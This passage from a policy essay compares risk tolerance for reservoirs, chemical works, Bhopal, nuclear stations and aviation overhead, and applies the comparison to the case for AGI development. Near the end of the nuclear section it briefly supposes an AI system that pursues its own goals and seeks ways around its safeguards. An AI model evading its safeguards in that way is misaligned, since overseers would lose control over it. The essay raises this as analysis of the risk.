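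His opponents say that an injury nobody could reasonably have prevented is a misfortune, like an earthquake, and gives the victim no claim on anyone in particular. They also point out that an accident needs two activities. The reservoir would have flooded nothing if Thomas Fletcher had not been mining, so calling the loss a cost of the mill already assumes that the mill was the intruder. This second objection is good when both sides run a business, but much weaker when the victims were asleep in their homes.

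Keating's argument works only when the business can pay and money can compensate for the loss. Money cannot compensate someone who has died, and a company whose accident costs more than the company is worth will leave its victims to bear part of the loss.

### Who lives near the plant, and what it costs to leave

Moving away protects people better from a factory than from traffic, because distance weakens a fire or an explosion and dilutes a gas. Planners can also keep people from settling nearby. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, generally advises against significant new housing where a resident's yearly risk of death from a nearby plant would exceed 10 in a million, according to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

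Many people who already live near such plants have little money to move. In 2014 a coalition of American environmental-justice groups mapped the areas around 3,433 sites that store dangerous chemicals. In the areas closest to them, the poverty rate was about 50% above the national average and homes were worth about a third less. That alone doesn't show that anyone was trapped, because poorer families may have chosen cheap houses near existing plants. Manuel Pastor and colleagues tested this explanation in a 2001 study of Los Angeles County. They found that hazardous-waste sites had been placed in minority neighbourhoods more than minority residents had moved towards the sites.

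If buyers pay less for a house near a plant, the discount is a kind of compensation. The economist Janet Currie and three colleagues measured it in 2015 with data on 1,600 openings and closings of American plants that emit toxic pollutants. When a plant opened, the value of homes within half a mile fell by about 11%, or $22,000 on a $200,000 house. Somebody who buys after the opening gets the discount, but a family that already owned the house would receive $22,000 less for it, which makes it harder for them to move away.

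The 11% also covers smells, noise and everyday pollution, so it is a poor measure of how buyers value the chance of a disaster. Buyers who don't know about that risk may not take it into account at all. In 1999 a petrol pipeline in Bellingham, Washington, ruptured and exploded, killing three young people. Julia Hansen and two colleagues found that houses near the pipeline sold at no measurable discount before the explosion, but did sell at a discount afterwards.

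Moving is difficult for other reasons too, so price differences are a poor guide to how much people want to get away. Patrick Bayer and colleagues estimated in 2009 what Americans would pay for cleaner air. When they allowed for the difficulty of leaving the region where a person grew up, their estimate was about three times as high as the one from house prices alone. Landlords also limit people's choices. In a later experiment, Peter Christensen and colleagues sent enquiries about rental homes near sources of toxic air pollution. For homes in the cleaner of these locations, landlords were 41% less likely to reply to enquirers with African American or Hispanic names than to those with white names. The researchers found no gap in the most polluted locations.

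Jobs are the benefit companies most often promise to the neighbours. In 2018, Michael Ash and James Boyce compared pollution and employment at American industrial sites and found no sign that the sites posing higher risks to their surroundings provided more jobs. Minority residents' share of the pollution risk was generally larger than their share of the jobs. A neighbour may still gain indirectly from the plant as a consumer, as Hansson's two factory neighbours do, but a consumer a hundred miles away can gain in the same way without bearing any of the risk.

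### Bhopal

The worst industrial accident on record began on the night of 2 December 1984, when water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, in central India, and a cloud of poisonous gas drifted over the city. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Safety Standards* gives an estimate of 3,000 dead and more than 200,000 severely injured. Indian officials later recorded over 5,000 deaths, and estimates that include later deaths from illness exceed 15,000. The operators had shut down the refrigeration that should have kept the tank cool, and the flare tower that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service. Union Carbide, the factory's American parent company, has always maintained that a saboteur let the water in.

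Poor families had settled right up to the factory, and few knew what it stored. The factory provided them with some jobs and Indian farmers with a pesticide. Any profits belonged to the shareholders. Union Carbide held 50.9% of the Indian subsidiary that ran the plant, and Indian investors, including state financial institutions, owned most of the rest. By 1984 the factory was losing money, which gave its managers a reason to spend less on maintenance.

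An American judge sent the victims' lawsuits to India in 1986. The Indian government had sought more than $3 billion on their behalf, but in 1989 it settled with Union Carbide for $470 million. Officials eventually upheld more than 570,000 claims for death or injury, so the settlement came to about $820 per claim before interest. In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement.

The same court had meanwhile adopted a rule stricter than the one in *Rylands*. After a gas leak in Delhi in 1985, it held that a company running a hazardous business must pay for all the harm it causes, with no exception for acts of God, and that larger and richer companies should pay more. This is close to the ideal rule for Keating's view. In 1988 the High Court of Madhya Pradesh, the state that includes Bhopal, relied on the rule when ordering Union Carbide to pay the victims interim compensation.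 But the government settled the following year, before any court had finally decided what the company owed.

Defenders of industrial risk can fairly answer that Bhopal was a badly run plant and that thousands of others have never killed a neighbour. This supports regulating plants well before an accident. But defenders who give this answer also concede that compensation, which was supposed to make a one-way risk fair, worked badly when there were very many victims.

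### Accidents that kill many people at once

Regulators have tried to compensate for this one-way risk by requiring it to be smaller. Dutch researchers proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for driving and 1 in a million a year for living near a factory. In the table that TU Delft reproduces, they class the factory risk as involuntary and without benefit. "Without benefit" is too strong if the neighbours use the product, but the hundredfold difference shows how much weight the researchers gave to choice and personal gain.

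A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit how many people one accident can kill. Each person near a factory can face the same one-in-a-million chance of being killed whether ten people live there or ten thousand, but with ten thousand, a single explosion might kill thousands. Engineers therefore also estimate societal risk, the yearly chance that one accident kills at least a given number of people. They plot it as an F-N curve, with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people on the vertical axis.

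Suppose a plant could have three accidents:

- one that kills 5 people, expected once in 1,000 years;
- one that kills 60, expected once in 10,000 years;
- one that kills 300, expected once in 100,000 years.

To find F for 50 deaths, an engineer adds the frequencies of the two larger accidents, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and gets 0.00011 a year, or about 1 in 9,100. For 100 deaths, only the largest accident counts, so F is 1 in 100,000 a year.

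HSE regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The imaginary plant would meet this criterion. HSE based it on a judgement about Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived among refineries and chemical stores. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* reports that a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery there led to a detailed study of the hazards. Parliament discussed the results, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The criterion therefore reflects what one government accepted in one place, and Hansson's distinction between accepted and acceptable risk applies to it as much as to cars.

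The criterion also applies to each site separately. A site at the limit has about a 1% chance of such an accident over 50 years. Britain had about 1,400 major-hazard sites in the 2000s. If all of them had been at the limit, the country could have expected one such accident every three or four years. HSE's estimates suggested that about 50 sites exceeded the limit for accidents that could harm 50 or more people.

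The Dutch government's decree *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004) set much lower figures. They follow the formula F = 0.001/N², so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. HSE's document gives a figure only for 50 deaths. The table extends it to other death tolls by assuming that an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer.

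| Deaths in one accident | British limit | Dutch comparison value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 (extended) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million (from the formula) |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 (extended) | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 (extended) | 1 in 1 billion |

At 50 deaths the Dutch figure is 500 times stricter than HSE's. The imaginary plant's risk would be 11 times the Dutch value at 10 deaths and 100 times the value at 100 deaths. But the two countries used their figures differently. HSE treats its figure as the limit of tolerable risk, and expects operators below it to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A Dutch authority could license a plant above or below its figure, but either way it had to justify the decision and describe how people nearby could get themselves to safety.

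The Dutch formula was in line with practice elsewhere. The Danish EPA (2009) reviewed several European countries and found them converging on the same values. The usual reason for requiring larger accidents to be more than proportionately rarer is that the public minds a thousand deaths in one explosion more than a thousand separate deaths on the road. British officials accept a version of this reasoning. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, HSE tells inspectors to take account of the possibility of many people "being killed in one go" when they judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

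Dutch flood experts expressed the same aversion with a formula that adds three times the standard deviation of yearly deaths to the expected number. A hazard with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing one person and a hazard with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 100 both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. The standard deviation is N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number killed and p is the yearly chance, which comes to about 0.1 for the first hazard and 1.0 for the second. The formula therefore gives 0.31 and 3.01, so the rarer and larger accident counts as nearly ten times as bad.

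The Dutch line allows a hazard that always kills 10 people to cause one expected death in 10,000 years, but allows a hazard that always kills 1,000 to cause only one in a million years. It therefore tolerates a hundred times as many expected deaths from the smaller accidents. For any one victim it makes no difference how many others die, so public dread alone seems a weak reason to accept a higher total. A better reason is that a very large accident does damage that the death count leaves out. It can overwhelm hospitals and leave too few people to care for survivors, as happened in Bhopal. Dutch officials make a similar point in Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), which describes group risk as a measure of social disruption.

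The Netherlands has since dropped the line because an evaluation found that F-N curves meant little to local politicians and residents, not because anyone decided it was too strict. Since 1 January 2024, authorities have instead used maps of the areas that a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could reach (Post, 2023, *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*). The limit of one in a million a year at any particular home still applies.

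### What a defender of AGI can take from the factory

Factories and reservoirs are counterexamples to the claim that nobody may endanger people who pose no danger in return. Rylands was free to keep a reservoir above a miner who could never have flooded him, and governments license chemical works near houses. Anyone who objects to AGI only because a few companies create the risk and everybody else bears it would also have to object to reservoirs and chemical works. A defender of AGI development can add that the benefits need not be local, since a pesticide made in one town may protect the crops of a whole country.

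The permission depends on the operator and regulator being able to list the ways the plant could fail and estimate how often each would happen. Without those estimates, there is no curve to compare with a limit. The worst accidents must be the rarest, the owner must be able to pay compensation, and enough people must survive for compensation to mean anything. A defender also cannot simply borrow the figure of 1 in 5,000, because HSE confines it to major industrial installations and warns that it may not be appropriate even for a dam burst.

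HSE also considers banning an activity if nobody can find a control measure they are confident will work. In 1967 Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporizes so readily that factories could hardly contain it. HSE says such bans are rare because advancing technology has brought most hazards under control, which helps the defender. But HSE is stricter about risks that people can still avoid creating. It advises against new houses beside a plant at levels of risk it would tolerate for houses already there, because refusing permission costs far less than making an existing site safer. By the same reasoning, a technology that nobody has finished building should meet a higher standard than one people already depend on.

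## Nuclear power stations: official limits on the risk to neighbours

A nuclear station, like a chemical works, endangers neighbours who pose no comparable danger in return. British and American regulators have published figures for how much of that danger they will tolerate, but they published none in the first twenty years of civil nuclear power. American regulators, whose work the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in the mid-1970s, instead made pessimistic assumptions about accidents, required several layers of protection and judged whether any "undue risk" remained. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from an ordinary reactor until 1975.

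### Starr's attempt to infer acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr suggested that accident statistics could show how much risk the public accepts. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recount that he had worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial reactors. Starr assumed that society arrives by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between a technology's risks and benefits. For each activity, he plotted the estimated deaths per hour of exposure against the benefit. He measured the benefit of a voluntary activity, such as hunting or skiing, by what people spend on it, and that of an involuntary one, such as electric power, by what it adds to their income.

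Starr concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. If they tolerate a pastime that causes one death per million hours, they would tolerate an imposed hazard that causes one death per billion hours. Someone exposed to that hazard for all 8,760 hours of a year would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of dying from it that year. Starr also found that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He used the method to set a criterion for nuclear power. Conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt station, and he took this as a level of risk society had already accepted.

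That last step assumes that a risk is acceptable because people accept it, an inference Hansson warned against. People may tolerate a hazard because they don't know how large it is or because they have no alternative. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, criticized both the relationships Starr drew from his data and the practice of inferring people's preferences from statistics.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how safe each ought to be. The respondents thought many of the existing risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already struck an acceptable balance. They also didn't see the riskier activities as generally more beneficial. They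 wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, but also for risks that were dreaded, poorly understood or outside people's control. Many involuntary hazards have these features too, so Starr's factor of a thousand may partly reflect dread. When researchers repeated the exercise almost 40 years later with a diverse group of Americans, the ranking of the risks had hardly changed.

Starr's study therefore gives some support to the view that imposed risks should be smaller than chosen ones, but very little to any particular ratio. British regulators later allowed workers ten times as much risk as the public.

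### The British limits

In 1986 the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk to gain a benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

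Hardly any large group of British workers faced a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000, so the regulators took that as the most a worker should have to tolerate. For a member of the public they divided it by ten, which gave 1 in 10,000 a year from any single large plant, nuclear or not. This happened to match the average British risk of dying in traffic at the time, and it is close to the current American risk of 1 in 9,300.

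An inspector who held an inquiry into another station, at Hinkley Point in Somerset, wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, because their designers could achieve it. An American pedestrian's risk from traffic is about twice that benchmark.

HSE calls a risk of 1 in a million a year, at the bottom of the scale, broadly acceptable. This was about the chance of being electrocuted at home, a danger that seldom changes anyone's behaviour. HSE estimated that most people near a modern station would be at or near this level, and that a few might be slightly above 1 in 100,000 a year.

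When the risk falls between the upper and lower figures, an operator must make it as low as reasonably practicable. A court explained in 1949 that this means comparing the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The operator may refuse an improvement only if these are grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. The courts have never said how large a disproportion counts as gross. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's current nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, takes a factor of ten as its starting point for high risks.

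Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 1,000 neighbours over the 40 years a station has left to run. It would prevent 0.4 deaths on average. If officials value preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would require the valve only if it cost less than that. If the test multiplied the benefit by ten, the operator would have to fit the valve at any cost up to £8 million.

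Operators must by law make any reasonably practicable improvement, whatever their level of risk, although inspectors will usually spend their time elsewhere if the risk is below 1 in a million. A risk above the upper limit doesn't automatically close a site. The figures are policy for inspectors, except for the limits on radiation doses, which are set by law. ONR may let a site above the limit continue if the operator has no practicable way of reducing the risk quickly. For example, some stores of old nuclear material cannot simply be switched off.

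### Risk to a person and risk from a plant

Each British figure above is the yearly chance that a particular person dies because of one plant. Other official figures give the yearly chance that a plant has an accident. The two kinds are easy to confuse because the same numbers appear in both.

| Yearly chance | Event | Whose risk it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | A given member of the public dies | One person's, from one plant | British upper limit |
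| 1 in 100,000 | A given member of the public dies | One person's, from one plant | British benchmark for new nuclear stations |
| 1 in a million | A given member of the public dies | One person's, from one plant | British "broadly acceptable" level |
| 1 in 100,000 | An accident eventually kills 100 or more | One nuclear site's | British upper target |
| 1 in 10 million | An accident eventually kills 100 or more | One nuclear site's | British lower target |
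| 1 in 10,000 | The core melts on a large scale | One reactor's | American design objective of 1983 |
| 1 in a million | A large amount of radioactive material escapes | One reactor's | American guideline of 1986 |

Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large release each year. A woman living at the fence might have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if that happened, so her yearly risk would be 1 in a million. A man fifty miles away, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, would face a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million. Individual risk therefore varies widely around the same reactor, and it would equal the accident frequency for everyone only if the accident were certain to kill everybody.

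The risks from separate reactors add up, as they do for chemical works. About 440 reactors operate around the world. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large release each year, there would be one about every 230 years on average.

The British figures are under review. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, told the prime minister that Britain had become the most expensive country in which to build nuclear projects, partly because regulators' decisions were out of proportion to the risks. He argued that the government, rather than the regulators, should define the national standard of tolerable risk. In March 2026 the energy minister, Michael Shanks, replied for the government that an independent panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the framework, and that ministers aimed to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 (Shanks, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Review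 2025*). Neither Fingleton nor Shanks proposes to let operators decide how much risk the public should bear.

### The American safety goals

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led two official inquiries to ask the NRC for a clearer statement of how safe a reactor had to be. Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, made one of several proposals, suggesting an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on each person's yearly risk and a design target of 1 in 100 million. He thought owners' wish to protect an expensive plant would often make them more careful than any limit based on public danger. But he accepted that the NRC would have to require remote sites and containment buildings, because these protect the public without protecting the plant. Carmakers' slowness to protect pedestrians fits the same pattern.

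The NRC settled its policy in 1986. It stated the general aim that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, and gave two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

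About 620,000 of 340 million Americans die of cancer each year, or 1 in 550. The cancer objective allows an added risk of one thousandth of that, or 1 in 550,000, so a neighbour's yearly risk could rise from about 1,818 in a million to 1,820 in a million. The same method gives about 1 in 1.7 million for accidental death, since accidents kill roughly 200,000 Americans a year. Both results are much nearer to Britain's broadly acceptable level than to its upper limit.

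The cancer objective would permit one extra death every five or six years among 100,000 people living within ten miles, and nearly two a year among a million. Because the permitted number of deaths rises with the population, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety described the objective as a goal for individual risk. The NRC's other general aim partly addresses the total risk, by requiring the risks to society to be comparable to, or less than, those of generating electricity by competing methods.

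The goals guide the NRC in writing and judging its rules. A company that meets the goals must still follow the regulations to get a licence. In 2026 the NRC proposed to drop one of those rules, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* quotes the agency's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that this would make the rules clearer without lowering the standard of safety.

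### What an operator must show before starting

In Britain a company needs a site licence before it can install or operate a reactor. The licence has 36 conditions, and breaking one is a criminal offence. The company must also produce a safety case, the body of evidence that its plant is safe enough. It must show that it has followed established good practice and that no further improvement would be reasonably practicable. If it can't show this, it has not met its duty, even if nobody has shown that the plant is dangerous.

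Large accidents are so rare that engineers cannot estimate their frequency by counting them. Instead, they trace the sequences of smaller failures that could lead to one and estimate the chance of each step, using records of similar pumps, valves and switches in other plants. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years, and each of two safety systems fails once in 1,000 times it is needed. If the systems fail independently, the yearly chance of an accident is 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100 million.

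The chance of an accident depends heavily on the assumption that the two systems fail independently. Suppose that one in every 100 failures of the first system has a cause that also disables the second, such as a flood, a fire or a confused operator. The chance of an accident then rises elevenfold, to about 1 in 9 million, even though each system is as reliable as before.

Human error is especially hard to estimate. Engineers have good data on slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but much less on errors by people who misunderstand the state of the plant. At Three Mile Island the operators misread their instruments and deliberately turned off the emergency cooling. The Health and Safety Executive admitted that it could not predict precisely how often such mistakes would happen. It judged that good design could keep them and other unquantified factors from increasing the chance of a large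 release more than tenfold. With these factors included, it put that chance at well below 1 in 100,000 a year for a modern station.

A regulator can compare results of this kind with its targets. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* makes this comparison for the type of reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point, as part of its safety case. The design objectives for that reactor match Britain's broadly acceptable levels of risk. Critics doubt that the calculations deserve so much trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* found the American industry's risk studies inadequate.

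### Chernobyl and Fukushima against the estimates

The world's power reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a core melt per year, there should have been about two melts so far. That is roughly in line with the three accidents that have wrecked the cores of large power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted.

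Chernobyl and Fukushima also released large amounts of radioactive material, so large releases have been much more frequent than the targets. At a frequency of 1 in a million per reactor-year, we would expect 0.02 such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and at 1 in 100,000 we would expect 0.2. If every reactor had met the laxer figure, the chance of two or more large releases would have been below 2%, so the world's reactors as a group were almost certainly less safe than that. But the British estimate was for modern British designs and the American guideline was for American plants, so the record doesn't directly refute either of them.

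At Chernobyl the operators disabled one safety system after another over several hours to allow an experiment, and the reactor had no containment building of the Western kind. HSE argued that the automatic shutdown systems in British plants would make such a sequence extremely difficult. Fukushima is harder to explain away, because it happened in a rich country with an experienced industry. An earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the emergency generators, so the safety systems failed together from a common cause. The station's defences had been designed for a wave less than half as high. Three years earlier, the operating company's own engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not raised the defences.

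The accidents killed fewer people than one might expect from their frequency. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl explosion, and a group of United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Higher estimates, of up to 60,000 deaths, come from adding up very small risks to people across much of Europe. They depend on the assumption that even a tiny dose raises cancer risk in proportion, a model that the NRC is now reconsidering. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, but the evacuation and its aftermath contributed to more than 2,300 deaths.

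Given these figures, a reactor can miss its accident target while most of its neighbours' individual risks stay low. The figures also leave out much of the damage. Soviet authorities resettled about 350,000 people after Chernobyl, and the Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that the accident cost more than three times the economic benefit from all the other Soviet nuclear plants.

### The comparison with coal

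The strongest argument for accepting nuclear power is that refusing it has often meant burning coal. The research website Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, generating that much electricity from coal would kill nearly 200 people a year, while generating it from nuclear power would kill about one person every four years.

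The result holds even if Chernobyl's death toll is high. Nuclear stations have produced about 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s. If Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people, that adds 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, about a fortieth of the figure for coal.

American regulators compared nuclear power with coal from the start. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 terawatt-hours. It proposed that a nuclear plant with the same output should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, with a goal of fewer than two. Even at the upper limit, a nuclear plant would have caused no more deaths than the lowest estimate for coal.

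Rejecting nuclear power can therefore cause deaths. In 2019 Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors after Fukushima was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because fossil-fuel plants replaced much of the lost output. The argument is weaker where wind or solar power would replace the reactor, because their death rates are about as low as nuclear power's. The argument works because both the reactor and its alternative have long records, so people can compare the danger they would take on with the danger they would avoid.

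### The station and the four features

As with a factory, the risk runs one way, so the case for permitting the station has to rest on the other three features.

The risk to each person is small, and a regulator checks this. At 1 in a million a year, somebody who lived near a station for 80 years would have about a 1 in 12,500 chance of dying because of it. An American's chance of dying on the road over the same period is more than a hundred times as high.

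People can reduce their risk by moving away from a nuclear power station, and regulators also reduce it by keeping stations away from dense populations. The British government now plans to revise the population limits for new sites so that companies can build in more places. Moving gives less protection against the worst accidents, and fallout crosses borders. The Health and Safety Executive noted that some French reactors could in principle affect southern England, but it had no estimates of their risk to include in its own estimates.

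A household next to the station benefits little more from its electricity than one 200 miles away that bears almost none of the risk. An indirect exchange like the one between Hansson's factory neighbours could still make this fair. Compensation is incomplete because American law caps the industry's liability for one accident at about $16 billion, a small fraction of what Fukushima has cost.

### Russell and the burden of proof

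Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, uses nuclear licensing to argue that the burden of proof should fall on AI developers. A company that wants to run a reactor must show in advance that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. Russell thinks a company that wants to build a system more capable than people should have to show the same about losing control of it. If developers can't do this because nobody understands their systems well enough, he thinks they should be refused permission, just as a regulator would refuse to license a reactor whose builders couldn't explain why it was safe. An extinction risk above 10%, which is Hubinger's estimate, would be far too high to meet this standard.

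Khlaaf and Myers West also use nuclear regulation to criticise AI companies, but they consider the danger of extinction speculative. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job is to measure the risk, and the public and its representatives decide how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision too, and have used the language of safety engineering without its standards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise find that AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. For instance, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, whereas a nuclear safety case begins with a list of what could go wrong.

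Defenders of AI development can answer that a duty to prove safety first would have stopped many useful inventions. The Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation Mistakes of Omission and Commission* makes this case, noting that the effects of a complex project often cannot be fully studied in advance. Deaths from coal show that excessive caution can be deadly. Defenders can also argue that, because regulators licensed reactors for nearly two decades before anyone could calculate the overall risk, the lack of a reliable estimate cannot by itself be a reason to forbid a technology.

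The nuclear precedent is a good answer to a critic who demands a precise probability, but it doesn't remove the burden of proof. In 1956 the American regulator told Congress that public safety depended on recognizing all the accidents that could release dangerous amounts of radiation, making them acceptably improbable, and protecting the public if one happened anyway. Containment buildings and remote sites were meant to limit the harm if the engineers had misjudged the reactor. An AI company that relied on this precedent would need to show what would limit the harm if it had misjudged its system.

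Even present-day nuclear methods might not supply the proof Russell wants. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and ONR does not use its numerical framework for security, where the threat is an intelligent adversary who plans. Unlike a pump, the AI system that Häggström fears would pursue goals of its own and might look for a way around its safeguards, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates could greatly understate the danger.

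## Aircraft overhead: an accepted risk that is neither mutual nor easily avoided

Anyone who rejects AGI on the grounds that a few companies would endanger everyone else, and that nobody could avoid the danger, has to explain why flying is acceptable. A family asleep at home poses no danger to the airliner above it. The family could move away from a chemical works or a reactor, but it could hardly find a place to live that no aircraft cross. Yet very few people think airlines wrong the people they fly over.

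### Two aircraft, and an aircraft above a house

Fletcher used aviation to illustrate his test. Two aircraft in the same airspace put each other at risk of a collision. Because the risk is reciprocal, an owner who wants damages must show that the other side was negligent. Homeowners create no such risk for the aircraft above them. If an aircraft crashes into a house, the homeowner should be able to recover damages even if the pilot and the aircraft's owner took every care. The American Law Institute had recently adopted this view. Its 1965 draft imposed strict liability only for abnormal aviation risks, but the following year its members voted to cover all aviation risks to buildings on the ground.

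Delaware Code's *Uniform State Aeronautics Law* makes an aircraft's owner "absolutely liable" for injuries on the ground but leaves collisions between aircraft to the ordinary rules for accidents on land, which is the contrast Fletcher draws. Britain's *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* lets people on the ground recover without proving negligence, unless their own negligence contributed to the damage. But they cannot sue for trespass or nuisance merely because an aircraft passes over at a reasonable height. Allowing the flights while compensating people for the damage is very much what Fletcher's theory recommends.

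Most American states have abandoned this rule. Twenty-three adopted a 1922 uniform act imposing it, but the drafters withdrew the act as obsolete in 1943. By 1987 only six states still held owners strictly liable, and according to a later Delaware judgment published by FindLaw, four jurisdictions keep a version of the act.

The 1987 count comes from *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*, in which an aircraft ran out of fuel and came down on a garage roof in Seattle, doing $3,199.89 of damage. Justice Callow, writing for Washington's Supreme Court, held that the garage's owner had to prove negligence. He reasoned that regulation and due care could make such accidents rare enough, that aviation was in common use, and that its value to the community outweighed its dangers. Passengers also had to prove negligence, so he saw no reason for a special rule for people on the ground. The dissent thought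 there were compelling reasons to protect a "wholly innocent person on the ground".

Common usage is a worse proxy for reciprocity in aviation than in driving, because many people buy tickets but very few pilot aircraft. Regular passengers do take part in an indirect exchange of the kind Hansson allows, since their fares help pay for flights over each other's houses. But Stefan Gössling and Andreas Humpe estimated that only about 11% of the world's population flew in 2018, so most people took no part in the exchange that year.

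### Deaths on the ground

The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 33 people on the ground killed in airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, and four more in accidents involving corporate jets. It was an unusually bad year. An Air India jet crashed just after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 19 people on the ground, and a UPS cargo aircraft crashed after losing an engine on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, killing 12. These counts exclude light aircraft. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, which includes them, reports that 5 of the 321 people who died in US civil aviation accidents in 2024 were not on board.

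| Deaths counted | Deaths in the year | Population | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, airliners, average for 2020–2024 | 2.2 | 8.0 billion | 1 in 3.6 billion |
| World, airliners and corporate jets, 2025 | 37 | 8.2 billion | 1 in 220 million |
| United States, all civil aircraft, 2024 | 5 | 340 million | 1 in 68 million |

An American's risk of dying as a pedestrian, 1 in 50,000, is more than a thousand times the highest of these figures. The level of risk that British regulators call broadly acceptable is 68 times the highest figure.

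The risk is greater near airports. Thompson, Rabouw and Cooke (2001), in *The Risk of Groundling Fatalities from Unintentional Airplane Crashes*, put the average American's risk of being killed on the ground by a crashing airplane at 1.2 in 100 million a year, or 1 in 83 million. They found that the risk varies about a hundredfold with distance from an airport and falls rapidly beyond the first two miles. Someone who faced a hundred times the average risk would still have only a 1 in 830,000 chance of dying this way in a year. Moving farther from an airport therefore reduces the risk, but few people would move to avoid a risk that small.

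These figures cover only accidents, but from 2001 to 2025 deliberate misuse of aircraft was a much greater danger to Americans on the ground. On 11 September 2001 hijackers killed about 2,700 people on the ground. Spread over those 25 years, that is about 110 deaths a year, or an annual risk of 1 in 3 million for each American, more than 25 times the accident risk that Thompson and colleagues estimated.

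### One in a billion per flight hour

Regulators limit the risk of accidents partly by certifying aircraft designs. Their strictest numerical standard is for catastrophic failure conditions, roughly those that would destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. Each must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

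The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from an overall objective of fewer than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing that limit equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

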